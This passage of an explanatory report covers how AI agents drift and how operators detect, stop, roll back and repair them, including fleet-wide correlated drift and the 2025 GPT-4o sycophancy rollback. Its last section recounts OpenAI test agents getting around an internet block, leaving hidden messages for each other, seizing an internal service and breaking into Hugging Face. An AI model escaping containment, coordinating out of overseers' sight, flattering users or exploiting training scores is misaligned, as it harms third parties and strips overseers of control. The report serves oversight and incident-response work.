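An operator can't use these counts to estimate how often to expect such behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. Nothing suggests that the models had changed since release, so the actions aren't evidence of drift. The count includes unsanctioned actions whether or not they could be undone, and its denominator is whole runs, so it isn't comparable with the 0.8%.

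### Whether agents take reversibility into account

Agents would do less lasting harm if they were more careful with actions that people can't undo. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to changes in risk by varying six features. One was reversibility, defined as the extent to which people can restore the affected thing after the action. A file in a recycle bin is at the reversible end of the scale, and confidential information exposed to the public is at the irreversible end. The definition covers technical reversal more clearly than the consequences for people who relied on the thing while it was missing.

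AURA-Eval tested 20 models on 1,249 cases built from 157 recorded agent tasks. Where possible, it rewrote each task to change one feature, such as making a deletion permanent, and kept the rest the same. Each record stopped just before a risky decision, and the model had to give its next thought and action. Three other models then voted on whether the action avoided the risk. AURA-Eval doesn't score how reversible an action is.

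All the models did worse when they could not safely carry out the request as given and should have asked, warned, proposed an alternative or refused. The leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of these cases, compared with 5% to 7% when a safe way existed. General-purpose open-weight models, which anyone can download, acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of cases with no safe way and 12% to 22% of cases with one.

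In cases with no safe way to complete the task, responses were most often unsafe after changes to oversight (60%) and to the number of people or things affected (57%), ahead of changes to reversibility. Removing the chance for someone to review or stop an action made 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe. In one scenario, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but they sent the same data once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available. Sending such data is nearly irreversible, so a pause would have been most useful here.

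The automated safety verdicts agreed with human ones in 79% of the cases people checked, so small differences between the rates mean little. The test also covers only the next decision of an unchanged model. A drifted agent might be less careful, and it would face many such decisions over a long task.

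## Stopping a drifted agent and repairing the damage

In the refund example, the accountant recognised the drift on 22 March, but the agent kept paying for two more days. A full response has six steps: staff decide to stop the agent, halt every running copy, revoke its credentials, restore an earlier version, find everything the agent touched, and repair the damage. The response time covers only the first three steps, because the agent has stopped acting by then. Delays in the other three still add to the lasting harm, because more of the agent's earlier actions become impossible to undo as time passes.

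### Deciding to stop

People can be slow to stop a machine even when the danger is visible and anyone present could stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt AI systems and how, describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man got caught in an escalator, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later.

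The evidence that an agent has drifted is often just a pattern in the accounts, and few people have the authority to act on it. If the agent handles refunds, an accountant who notices the pattern may have to persuade a manager who would then have to process 400 requests a day by hand, perhaps because of a false alarm. Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage, for example if a booking agent has cancelled a customer's old reservation but not yet made the new one. A company can save time by deciding in advance who may stop the agent and on what evidence.

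Few laws require a company to stop an AI system that is already in operation. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires a company to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The company itself judges whether it has reason, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

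### Halting every copy and revoking its credentials

An agent's program, its model and its tools often run on different companies' machines, so no single switch stops everything. Perez lists six places where people can intervene:

| What people stop | What can go wrong or continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Other systems may still carry out instructions it has already given | Model provider |
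| Access to tools | The program may retry or find another tool | Company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | Someone or something can restart the program elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Export controls restrict buying processors, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
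| The power supply | The cut may corrupt logs, and effects on other systems remain | Utility or data centre |

For the refund agent, the fastest step is probably to cut its access to the payment system, which the retailer controls. The agent could go on promising refunds but couldn't pay them. Payments already in the queue would still go out unless someone cancelled them.

Revoking credentials is slow when staff don't know which ones the agent has. The PocketOS agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, so a list of the credentials issued to it wouldn't have included the token. Replacing every credential the agent could have read is safer, but this can break other programs that use the old ones. Staff also have to look for accounts the agent opened for itself.

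Victims can usually block an agent only from their own systems. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Some stops affect far more users than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the bypass the government had cited. This case did not involve drift, but a manager who can stop an agent only by cutting off every customer will probably wait for stronger evidence before acting.

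### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez also studied real incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and applied them to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded each incident for whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

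Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In about 80% of these, the models agreed on what stopped the system, and in about 60% they agreed on feasibility. Perez resolved disagreements under a procedure he had fixed in advance, and decided disputed cases himself when they involved agents or physical harm. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

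| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic, such as a tool that only returns an output | 883 | 17.6% |
| Assistive, supporting a human decision | 210 | 22.9% |
| Autonomous, acting over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 31.7% |

The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm, but it doesn't show that autonomous software agents are easier to stop. The autonomous group includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. A car crash is hard to miss, and a regulator can suspend a test permit, as California did with the driverless-car company Pony.ai in 2021. An agent that drifts inside a company's refund system may not attract that kind of attention. Autonomy was also one of the categories on which the two models agreed least.

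The sample can't show how likely an operator is to stop a drifted agent. If someone stops a system before it does any damage, the case is less likely to reach the database, so the true share of stops could be higher. Drift that nobody has noticed is also missing from the database, so the true share could instead be lower. The rates also don't measure how quickly people react. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop, so a deletion that takes nine seconds would normally count as unstopped even if people reacted quickly.

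Only 32 of the 241 stops in the study came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest. In most cases where a stop was possible but absent, Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing. Among autonomous systems, however, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that giving someone the authority to stop an agent may not be enough.

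### Restoring an earlier version of the agent

How to restore an agent depends on where the change is stored. If it is in the agent's memory, the operator can restore a copy of the notes from before the drift began, provided one exists and staff can work out when that was. With daily copies, they can test one from the middle of the period on old requests, see whether the agent had already changed, and repeat the test on the half that contains the change. In the refund example, five tests are enough to find the day. If the drift was gradual, the date they choose depends on how much change they are willing to accept. Restoring an old copy also discards any useful notes written since.

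Deleting only the bad notes avoids this, but staff may miss some. If 50 of an agent's 100 notes are biased and staff delete 33 of the biased ones, about a quarter of the remaining 67 are still biased. In the impatience tests, a quarter was enough for nearly the full effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the clean-up might achieve almost nothing for a model like that. Staff therefore need to test the agent again after deleting notes.

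If the change is in the weights, the operator needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the drift. In a similar case in February 2026, Anthropic rolled back the training of Claude Mythos Preview after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its training tasks, according to an Anthropic post that Perez cites. The rollback was simpler because the model had not yet been released. After release, going back also removes anything useful the model has learned since the checkpoint, and the operator has to find any other models built from the drifted one.

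It can be hard to verify that those models have been found. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission gave Everalbum, a photo app company, 90 days to delete improperly obtained face data and any models developed with it. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement to confirm the deletion. Perez points out that outsiders can't easily check this kind of deletion, because people can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise.

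Retraining is necessary if no clean checkpoint exists or if the approved version was already faulty. It is probably the slowest option, because the developer has to find the cause of the behaviour, train the model again and repeat the pre-release tests. Meanwhile, the operator has to do without the agent or give it less to do.

Drift through reflection can be easy to remove by restarting the agent and deleting any conclusion it saved, but the agent may reason its way back to the same conclusion if its instructions stay the same. The retailer could explain the thirty-day rule in the instructions, for example by adding that suppliers refuse returns after thirty days. The agent would then have less reason to decide that the rule is only about customer loyalty.

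The refund agent has the same problem with its notes. If customers still rate every conversation and the agent still learns from the ratings, it can drift again after the February notes are restored. If it drifted at the same pace and took as long to stop, the retailer would lose another €46,000 by mid-April. The accountant would probably notice sooner the second time, but the retailer also needs to remove the cause, perhaps by keeping ratings out of the notes. None of the rules Perez surveyed specifies who may put a stopped system back into service or on what evidence, so the retailer has to decide both itself.

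### Finding and repairing what the agent touched

Restoring the agent doesn't reverse the decisions it has already made. In 23 days the refund agent decided 9,200 requests, about 920 of them wrongly. The wrong decisions aren't marked, so somebody has to review all 9,200. At one a minute, this takes 153 hours, or about four weeks for one person. A program could pick out only the late receipts. If customers return a fifth of the money, the company recovers €9,200, but it has to pay the reviewer and loses goodwill among the customers it asks to repay.

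AI agents could do some of this work. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on 50 repair tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. Each task began just after an agent had caused harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code, and gave the agent 15 or 50 steps to respond. In one task, the agent had posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It then deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the file in the right channel and explained the error to the people concerned.

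Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written repair plans to find out what people want from a repair. Participants rated each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and chose the one they would want the agent to carry out. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for speed made the odds of choosing a plan about 29% higher, an extra point for focus made them about 28% higher, and an extra point for comprehensiveness made them about 27% lower. The other five qualities, which included avoiding new harms and preventing a recurrence, had no reliable effect overall.

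After drift, a quick, narrow repair could mean reversing the few refunds the accountant happened to notice and leaving about 900 others, though wanting such a repair makes sense after a single accident. People also disagreed about which plans were better. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten plans for each task. A small model trained on the human comparisons chose one, and the agent carried it out. People who watched recordings preferred the results to the unaided agent's an estimated 67% of the time, a lead of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. When GPT-4.1 chose the plan using a written description of the eight qualities, the estimate was 61%, a lead of 75 points. Both methods helped most when the agent had only 15 steps.

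These are relative scores, so they don't show how often any of the agents fully repaired the damage. The agents were also given a description of the harm at the start, while an operator dealing with drift has to find the harm first. Giving the job to the drifted agent would be unwise because it may still classify its wrong refunds as good service.

### What legal reporting deadlines are for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires these developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days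 of discovering it. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same 24-hour rule, as Perez notes. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

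An agent can take many actions in that time. The table is for a hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour, 0.12% of them harmful, and that nobody stops before the deadline.

| Deadline | Actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24,000 | 29 |
| 2 days | 48,000 | 58 |
| 10 days | 240,000 | 288 |
| 15 days | 360,000 | 432 |

These deadlines are for telling the authorities, so they don't limit the exposure interval. A developer can stop the agent on the first day and report later. The deadlines don't limit detection latency either, because under the statute the 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, although an analysis by the California State Assembly described them as running from the incident itself. A developer that takes 12 weeks to notice an incident can still report it on time.

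Reports mainly help the authorities understand what happened and warn others. A report must include the nature and date of the incident, and the state may share it with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services also writes an annual anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The 24-hour rule could help people who are still in danger. But as Perez points out, neither California's law nor New York's gives anyone the power to halt the model. Ordinary reports are therefore more likely to reduce harm from later incidents than from the one reported.

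Deadlines for stopping a system are rare, and they allow days. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority can give an operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. A California law gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence, but only when the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

Most drift would never have to be reported in California, where reportable critical safety incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. The California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the Hugging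 Face intrusion. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for such conduct during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

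## When many copies of one agent drift together

Suppose a chain of 1,000 shops runs one copy of the refund agent in each shop. A single drifting copy loses the chain an extra €2,000 a day, so the chain reaches its €50,000 limit in 25 days. If all the copies drift at once, the chain loses €2 million a day and reaches the limit in 36 minutes. *Correlated drift* affects many copies at once because they share weights, memory or messages. Copies that share none of these can still drift in the same direction if they work under the same incentives.

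### What makes copies change together

Copies of an agent usually share the same model weights, so the surest way to change every copy is for the developer to replace those weights. Each copy changes as soon as the update reaches it.

Shared memory spreads drift more slowly, because a bad note affects a copy only after the copy reads it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent whose update to a billing record affects a planning agent's schedule, an analytics agent's dashboard and a compliance system's audit trail.

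Agents can use each other's notes without knowing that they share a memory. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a memory store that the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and couldn't finish it without the other's result. The researchers built two independent versions of the experiment. When the store was shared, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but they never did so in either version when each agent had a private store.

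GPT-6 Astra's agents read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs when they were asked to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 when Abrahamsson and colleagues removed that request. These results show that information passes between agents, but not that values do. In one run, an agent read another's number, judged it incorrect and submitted its own answer. It would be harder for an agent to check a note saying that generous refunds go well than to check a sum.

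Agents also influence each other through messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Agents may also find channels nobody meant them to have, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Copies that share no memory or messages can still change in the same direction because they face the same incentives. If customers in every shop reward refunds with high ratings, each copy will record in its private notes that refunds earn high ratings. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of agents' actions. Across 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, the task largely determined which external action they took, such as a payment or a deletion. In a second collection of records,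 a single malicious instruction in a shared resource led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action, although they were working on different tasks.

Private memory can keep some drift within a single copy. If Shao and colleagues had run many copies of their simulated service agent with separate notes, only the copy that received the customer's unreasonable request would have changed at that point. But private memory also prevents copies from learning from each other's useful experience. An operator who wants shared memory can at least record which copy wrote each note, so that staff can trace a bad note and find the copies that read it.

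### Why correlation changes the tail and not the average

Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of drifting in a given year. On average, ten copies drift whether or not they influence each other, but the range of likely outcomes is very different in the two cases.

| | Copies drift independently | Copies always drift together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that drift | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none drift | 0.004% | 99% |
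| Chance that more than 20 drift | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 drift | practically zero | 1% |

The chain can plan for drift if its copies drift independently, because it will have a handful of agents to correct almost every year. If all the copies drift together, there is a 90% chance that none will drift in ten years, so a clean record over that period is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

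Expected harm is the same in both columns if each drifted copy does the same damage and runs for the same length of time. That assumption may fail when all the copies drift at once, because only a limited number of staff can repair the damage. Reviewing 23 days of decisions by all the copies would take 1,000 people about four weeks, and more payments would become unrecoverable during that time.

### The effective number of independent agents

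Most fleets lie somewhere between the two columns. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if one copy's drift says nothing about another's and 1 if they always drift together. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses a standard formula for the variance, or spread, of an average over *N* agents that share a base model. If each agent has variance σ², the average has variance (σ² / *N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. With independent agents it would be σ² / *N*. The *effective number* is how many independent agents would give the same spread as the correlated ones:

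> effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation | Effective number for 10 copies | Effective number for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the fleet grows, the effective number of independent copies approaches 1 / *ρ*, so further copies barely increase it. A correlation of *ρ* = 0.01 would be hard to notice among ten copies, but it reduces 1,000 copies to the equivalent of 91 independent ones.

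The effective number measures spread, so an operator can't use it to work out how bad the worst case is. Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 copies, and each copy has a 1% chance of drifting. In the first fleet, a shared fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring and changes every copy, and the remaining risk is independent. In the second, a shared fault has a 2% chance of occurring and changes each copy with a probability of one half. Both fleets have a correlation of about 0.5 and an effective number of about two. But the worst realistic outcome in the first fleet is 1,000 drifted copies, while in the second it is around 500 and four times as likely.

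### Measured correlations

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether copies of an agent fail together. One agent did part of a task and handed it to a second, and fixed rules determined whether each had broken its requirements. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, one failed on 39.4% of 6,000 missions and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures was 0.92, which makes the two agents equivalent to 1.04 independent ones.

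A handoff can cause joint failures because the second agent starts from the first one's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that received the mission separately and never saw each other's work. In one of these designs, both copies still failed on 83% of the missions where at least one failed, compared with 90% in the handoff.

Replacing one of the two agents with a different company's model reduced the correlation to 0.82. The pair then failed together on 33.1% of missions, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Most of the joint failure therefore remained even when the agents used different models. Possible reasons are that some missions were hard for any model, that the handoff passed errors on, and that the two models had learned from similar data. Whether two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference.

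In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone. With 5 to 40 copies, the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

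The traders could see the market price, so they might have influenced each other. But in separate runs without a market, the average correlation between copies of the same model was almost as high, at 0.68 across four model families. The average between different models was 0.40, so ten agents running different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, splits the variation in agents' behaviour into three parts: one shared within a model family, one shared by all agents because of their circumstances, and one specific to each agent. If model families have nothing else in common, the correlation between different models equals the share due to circumstances. Applying this split to the figures without a market gives 40% for circumstances, 28% for the shared model and 32% for the individual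 agent. The 28% is probably too low, because Begin and colleagues suspect that the correlation between families comes from knowledge that all such models share.

They also found that copies become more alike after *preference optimisation*, a common form of training that teaches a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. Making the models' choices more random lowered the correlation, but only from 0.85 to 0.54 over the range in which accuracy held up. All these tests used two-answer questions about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations because many models learn the same misconceptions.

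An operator who wants less correlated agents can't rely on choosing models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much shared structure a compression program found in their written answers. It then tested whether pairs of models chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 among the least similar fifth. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halved the excess agreement but did not remove it.

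### From task failures to values

All these experiments measured whether agents failed the same tasks. Using the correlations for drift requires at least three assumptions.

The first assumption is that copies respond to pressure on their values as uniformly as they answer a hard question. This is plausible, since the same weights determine both responses, but a model may be less consistent in deciding when to bend a rule than in doing arithmetic.

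To drift together, copies would also have to face similar pressures. In the experiments, every agent faced the same mission or question. In the chain of shops, one copy may serve patient customers while another serves customers who demand refunds. Their drift would then be less correlated than the experiments suggest, unless the copies share their notes.

The third assumption is that a correlation measured on single tasks holds for changes that build up over months. Small differences between copies could cancel out over many customers, so that the copies end up behaving alike. The differences could also grow, if granting an early refund makes one copy more likely to grant others and this attracts more requests. None of these studies followed copies long enough to show which happens.

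The correlations are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many copies will drift. They matter most for copies that share a model and do similar work but have separate memories. If a developer changes the weights that all copies share, no experiment on task failures is needed to show that the correlation is close to 1.

### Why a larger fleet doesn't remove the risk

Insurers and banks reduce risk by spreading it over many customers whose losses are largely unrelated. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this fails for a fleet of agents that share a fault. In their model, each agent's loss comes partly from the shared fault, which occurs with probability *p* and causes an average loss of *M* per agent, and partly from unrelated faults, which cause an average loss of *μ* per agent. As the fleet grows, the unrelated losses average out, but the losses from the shared fault do not.

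They measure risk by the average loss in the worst share *t* of cases. For a very large fleet, and a shared fault no more common than *t*, it is:

> average loss per agent in the worst cases = *M* × *p* / *t* + *μ*

Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year and costs €1,000 per copy, while unrelated faults cost €5 per copy each year. The expected annual loss is €15 per copy. In the worst 5% of years, the shared fault occurs one time in five, so the average loss is €205 per copy, however many copies there are. If unrelated faults caused the whole €15, the average loss per copy in the worst 5% of years would fall towards €15 as the number of copies grew.

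This *loss floor* follows from the assumption that a shared fault exists and affects the whole fleet. The proof doesn't show that real agents built on the same model have such a fault, or how large *p* and *M* are. It also treats *M* as fixed, but the loss from drift depends on how long the drift continues, so stopping the copies sooner lowers the floor.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection can't lower the floor, but they derive this for irreversible actions that detection can't prevent. For those actions, the remaining options are to prevent them by other means or expose fewer copies to the shared fault. Moving half the fleet to a system without the fault would halve the part of the floor that the fault causes. The correlations between different models suggest that switching to another company's model would lower the floor by less.

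### When drift passes from copy to copy

Nagaraj and Lee also model a compromise that starts in one agent and spreads, rather than hitting every copy at once. This could roughly describe drift spreading through messages. The key quantity is the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes the problem.

Suppose each copy exchanges messages with ten others and has an 8% chance of passing its drift to each. A drifting copy then passes its drift to an average of 0.8 others, and the spread dies out after about five copies. At 15%, the average is 1.5. The drift then has a 58% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it reaches 58% of the fleet. A modest rise in how readily copies accept each other's conclusions can therefore spread drift from a few copies to most of the fleet.

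Dividing the fleet into ten groups that can't communicate with each other would limit a single outbreak to 5.8% of the copies. It would give little protection if the same customer ratings pushed copies in all ten groups towards generosity. The 5.8% figure also assumes that connections are random and that drift is equally likely to pass between any two connected copies. Nobody has measured how likely a change in values is to pass from one copy to another.

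Agents can also make a common fault worse by adjusting to each other. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, which doubles the fleet's average. Without a shared cause, this doesn't create a tail in a large fleet. But if agents defer to each other more under stress, the stress becomes a shared cause, even among agents built on different models.

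### Why common drift can be easier to detect

When all the copies change in the same way, a monitor can pool evidence from all of them. By the earlier rule of thumb, with one false alarm per million actions, a monitor needs just under 36,000 actions to detect that the share of bad ones has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. At 10 actions an hour each, one agent takes 149 days to supply that many, while a thousand agents take less than four hours. In both cases, the drift causes roughly 36 extra bad actions before the monitor detects it.

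Independent drift is harder to detect in a large fleet. If one copy in 1,000 drifts, the fleet's share of bad actions rises only from 0.1% to 0.1001%, so the operator has to monitor each copy separately. A thousand separate monitors also raise more false alarms. Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm per million actions lengthens the detection delay for each copy to about 223 days.

Ten copies that drift independently take about 540 extra bad actions before their monitors detect them. If all 1,000 drift together, they take 36 before the alarm and, if staff need two days to stop them, another 480. The similar totals weaken the case that correlation always makes the worst outcome worse, and all 1,000 drift together in only 1% of years. But each further day that staff take to respond adds 240 extra bad actions. Correlated drift is therefore tolerable here only if the operator pools the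 data and can stop every copy quickly.

Partial drift falls between these cases. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) simulated ten sensors, some of which changed at the same moment. Watching each sensor separately detected the change faster when one or two sensors changed, and adding up the evidence across sensors was faster when three or more did. Copies may also drift at different times, as they would if drift spread through a shared memory. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, describes a method that combines data streams while allowing for these delays, which helps most when the signal is weak.

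An easier way to monitor a fleet is to compare the copies and investigate any that stand out. This can catch a single drifted copy without anyone defining good behaviour in advance. It fails if all the copies have drifted in the same way, and if most have, the ones that stand out are those that still behave as approved. To detect shared drift, the operator needs a reference that hasn't changed, such as the fixed rule about receipts.

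Repair can also be simpler. If a shared update caused the drift, restoring the old weights corrects every copy, whereas ten copies that drifted separately may each need their notes restored from a different date. However, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can act on the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. When several organisations' agents share a platform, each organisation can restore only its own agents and must persuade the others to do the same.

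### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a single OpenAI update changed every instance of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

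| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version again, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

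The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the dates for free and paying users. The detection latency, counted from the start of the release, was about three days, and the response time was about two. The change in instructions reduced the problem before the old version was restored.

OpenAI had tested and approved the version that caused the problem, so the behaviour was learned in training and noticed later. ChatGPT was also mainly answering questions, not acting through tools. Still, the cause resembles the one in the refund example. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

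The GPT‑4o sycophancy case supports the argument that large fleets reveal common changes quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI used their feedback as part of its evidence over the weekend. A single company using one copy of the model might have taken months to conclude that it had become too agreeable. One rollback then corrected the model for everyone, although it couldn't reverse decisions people had made on the model's advice.

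Before the release, OpenAI had compared the update with the existing version, which gave it an unchanged reference, on a small group of users who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the ratings rewarded the behaviour that it later had to remove.

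## The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and used the internet to break into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

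Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, followed by a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work during six days at OpenAI. They did this for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied the data, set the period under review and could redact confidential details.

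### From the first sign to the last shutdown

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tried to get around a block on internet access and failed |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal software service |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through that service; around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
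| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert; staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; staff found that agents had taken control of the service and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
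| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitor detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the main model involved and related versions |

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the research model's training to 11 June. By then, agents had been leaving messages on the service for a month, and the research model could read them.

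On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again, because during its own investigation it had found Hugging Face credentials that needed to be cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

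### How the latency depends on the onset

Detection took anywhere from 9 to 91 days, depending on which event counts as the onset:

| Possible onset | Days until recognition on 20 July | Days until the last shutdown on 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April: agents first wrote a file to the internal service | 91 | 100 |
| 8 May: an agent tried to get around the internet block | 73 | 82 |
| 26 May: agents reached the internet through the service | 55 | 64 |
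| 26 June: agents gained administrator rights over the service | 24 | 33 |
| 8 July: agents reached the internet after the restart | 12 | 21 |
| 11 July: agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face | 9 | 18 |

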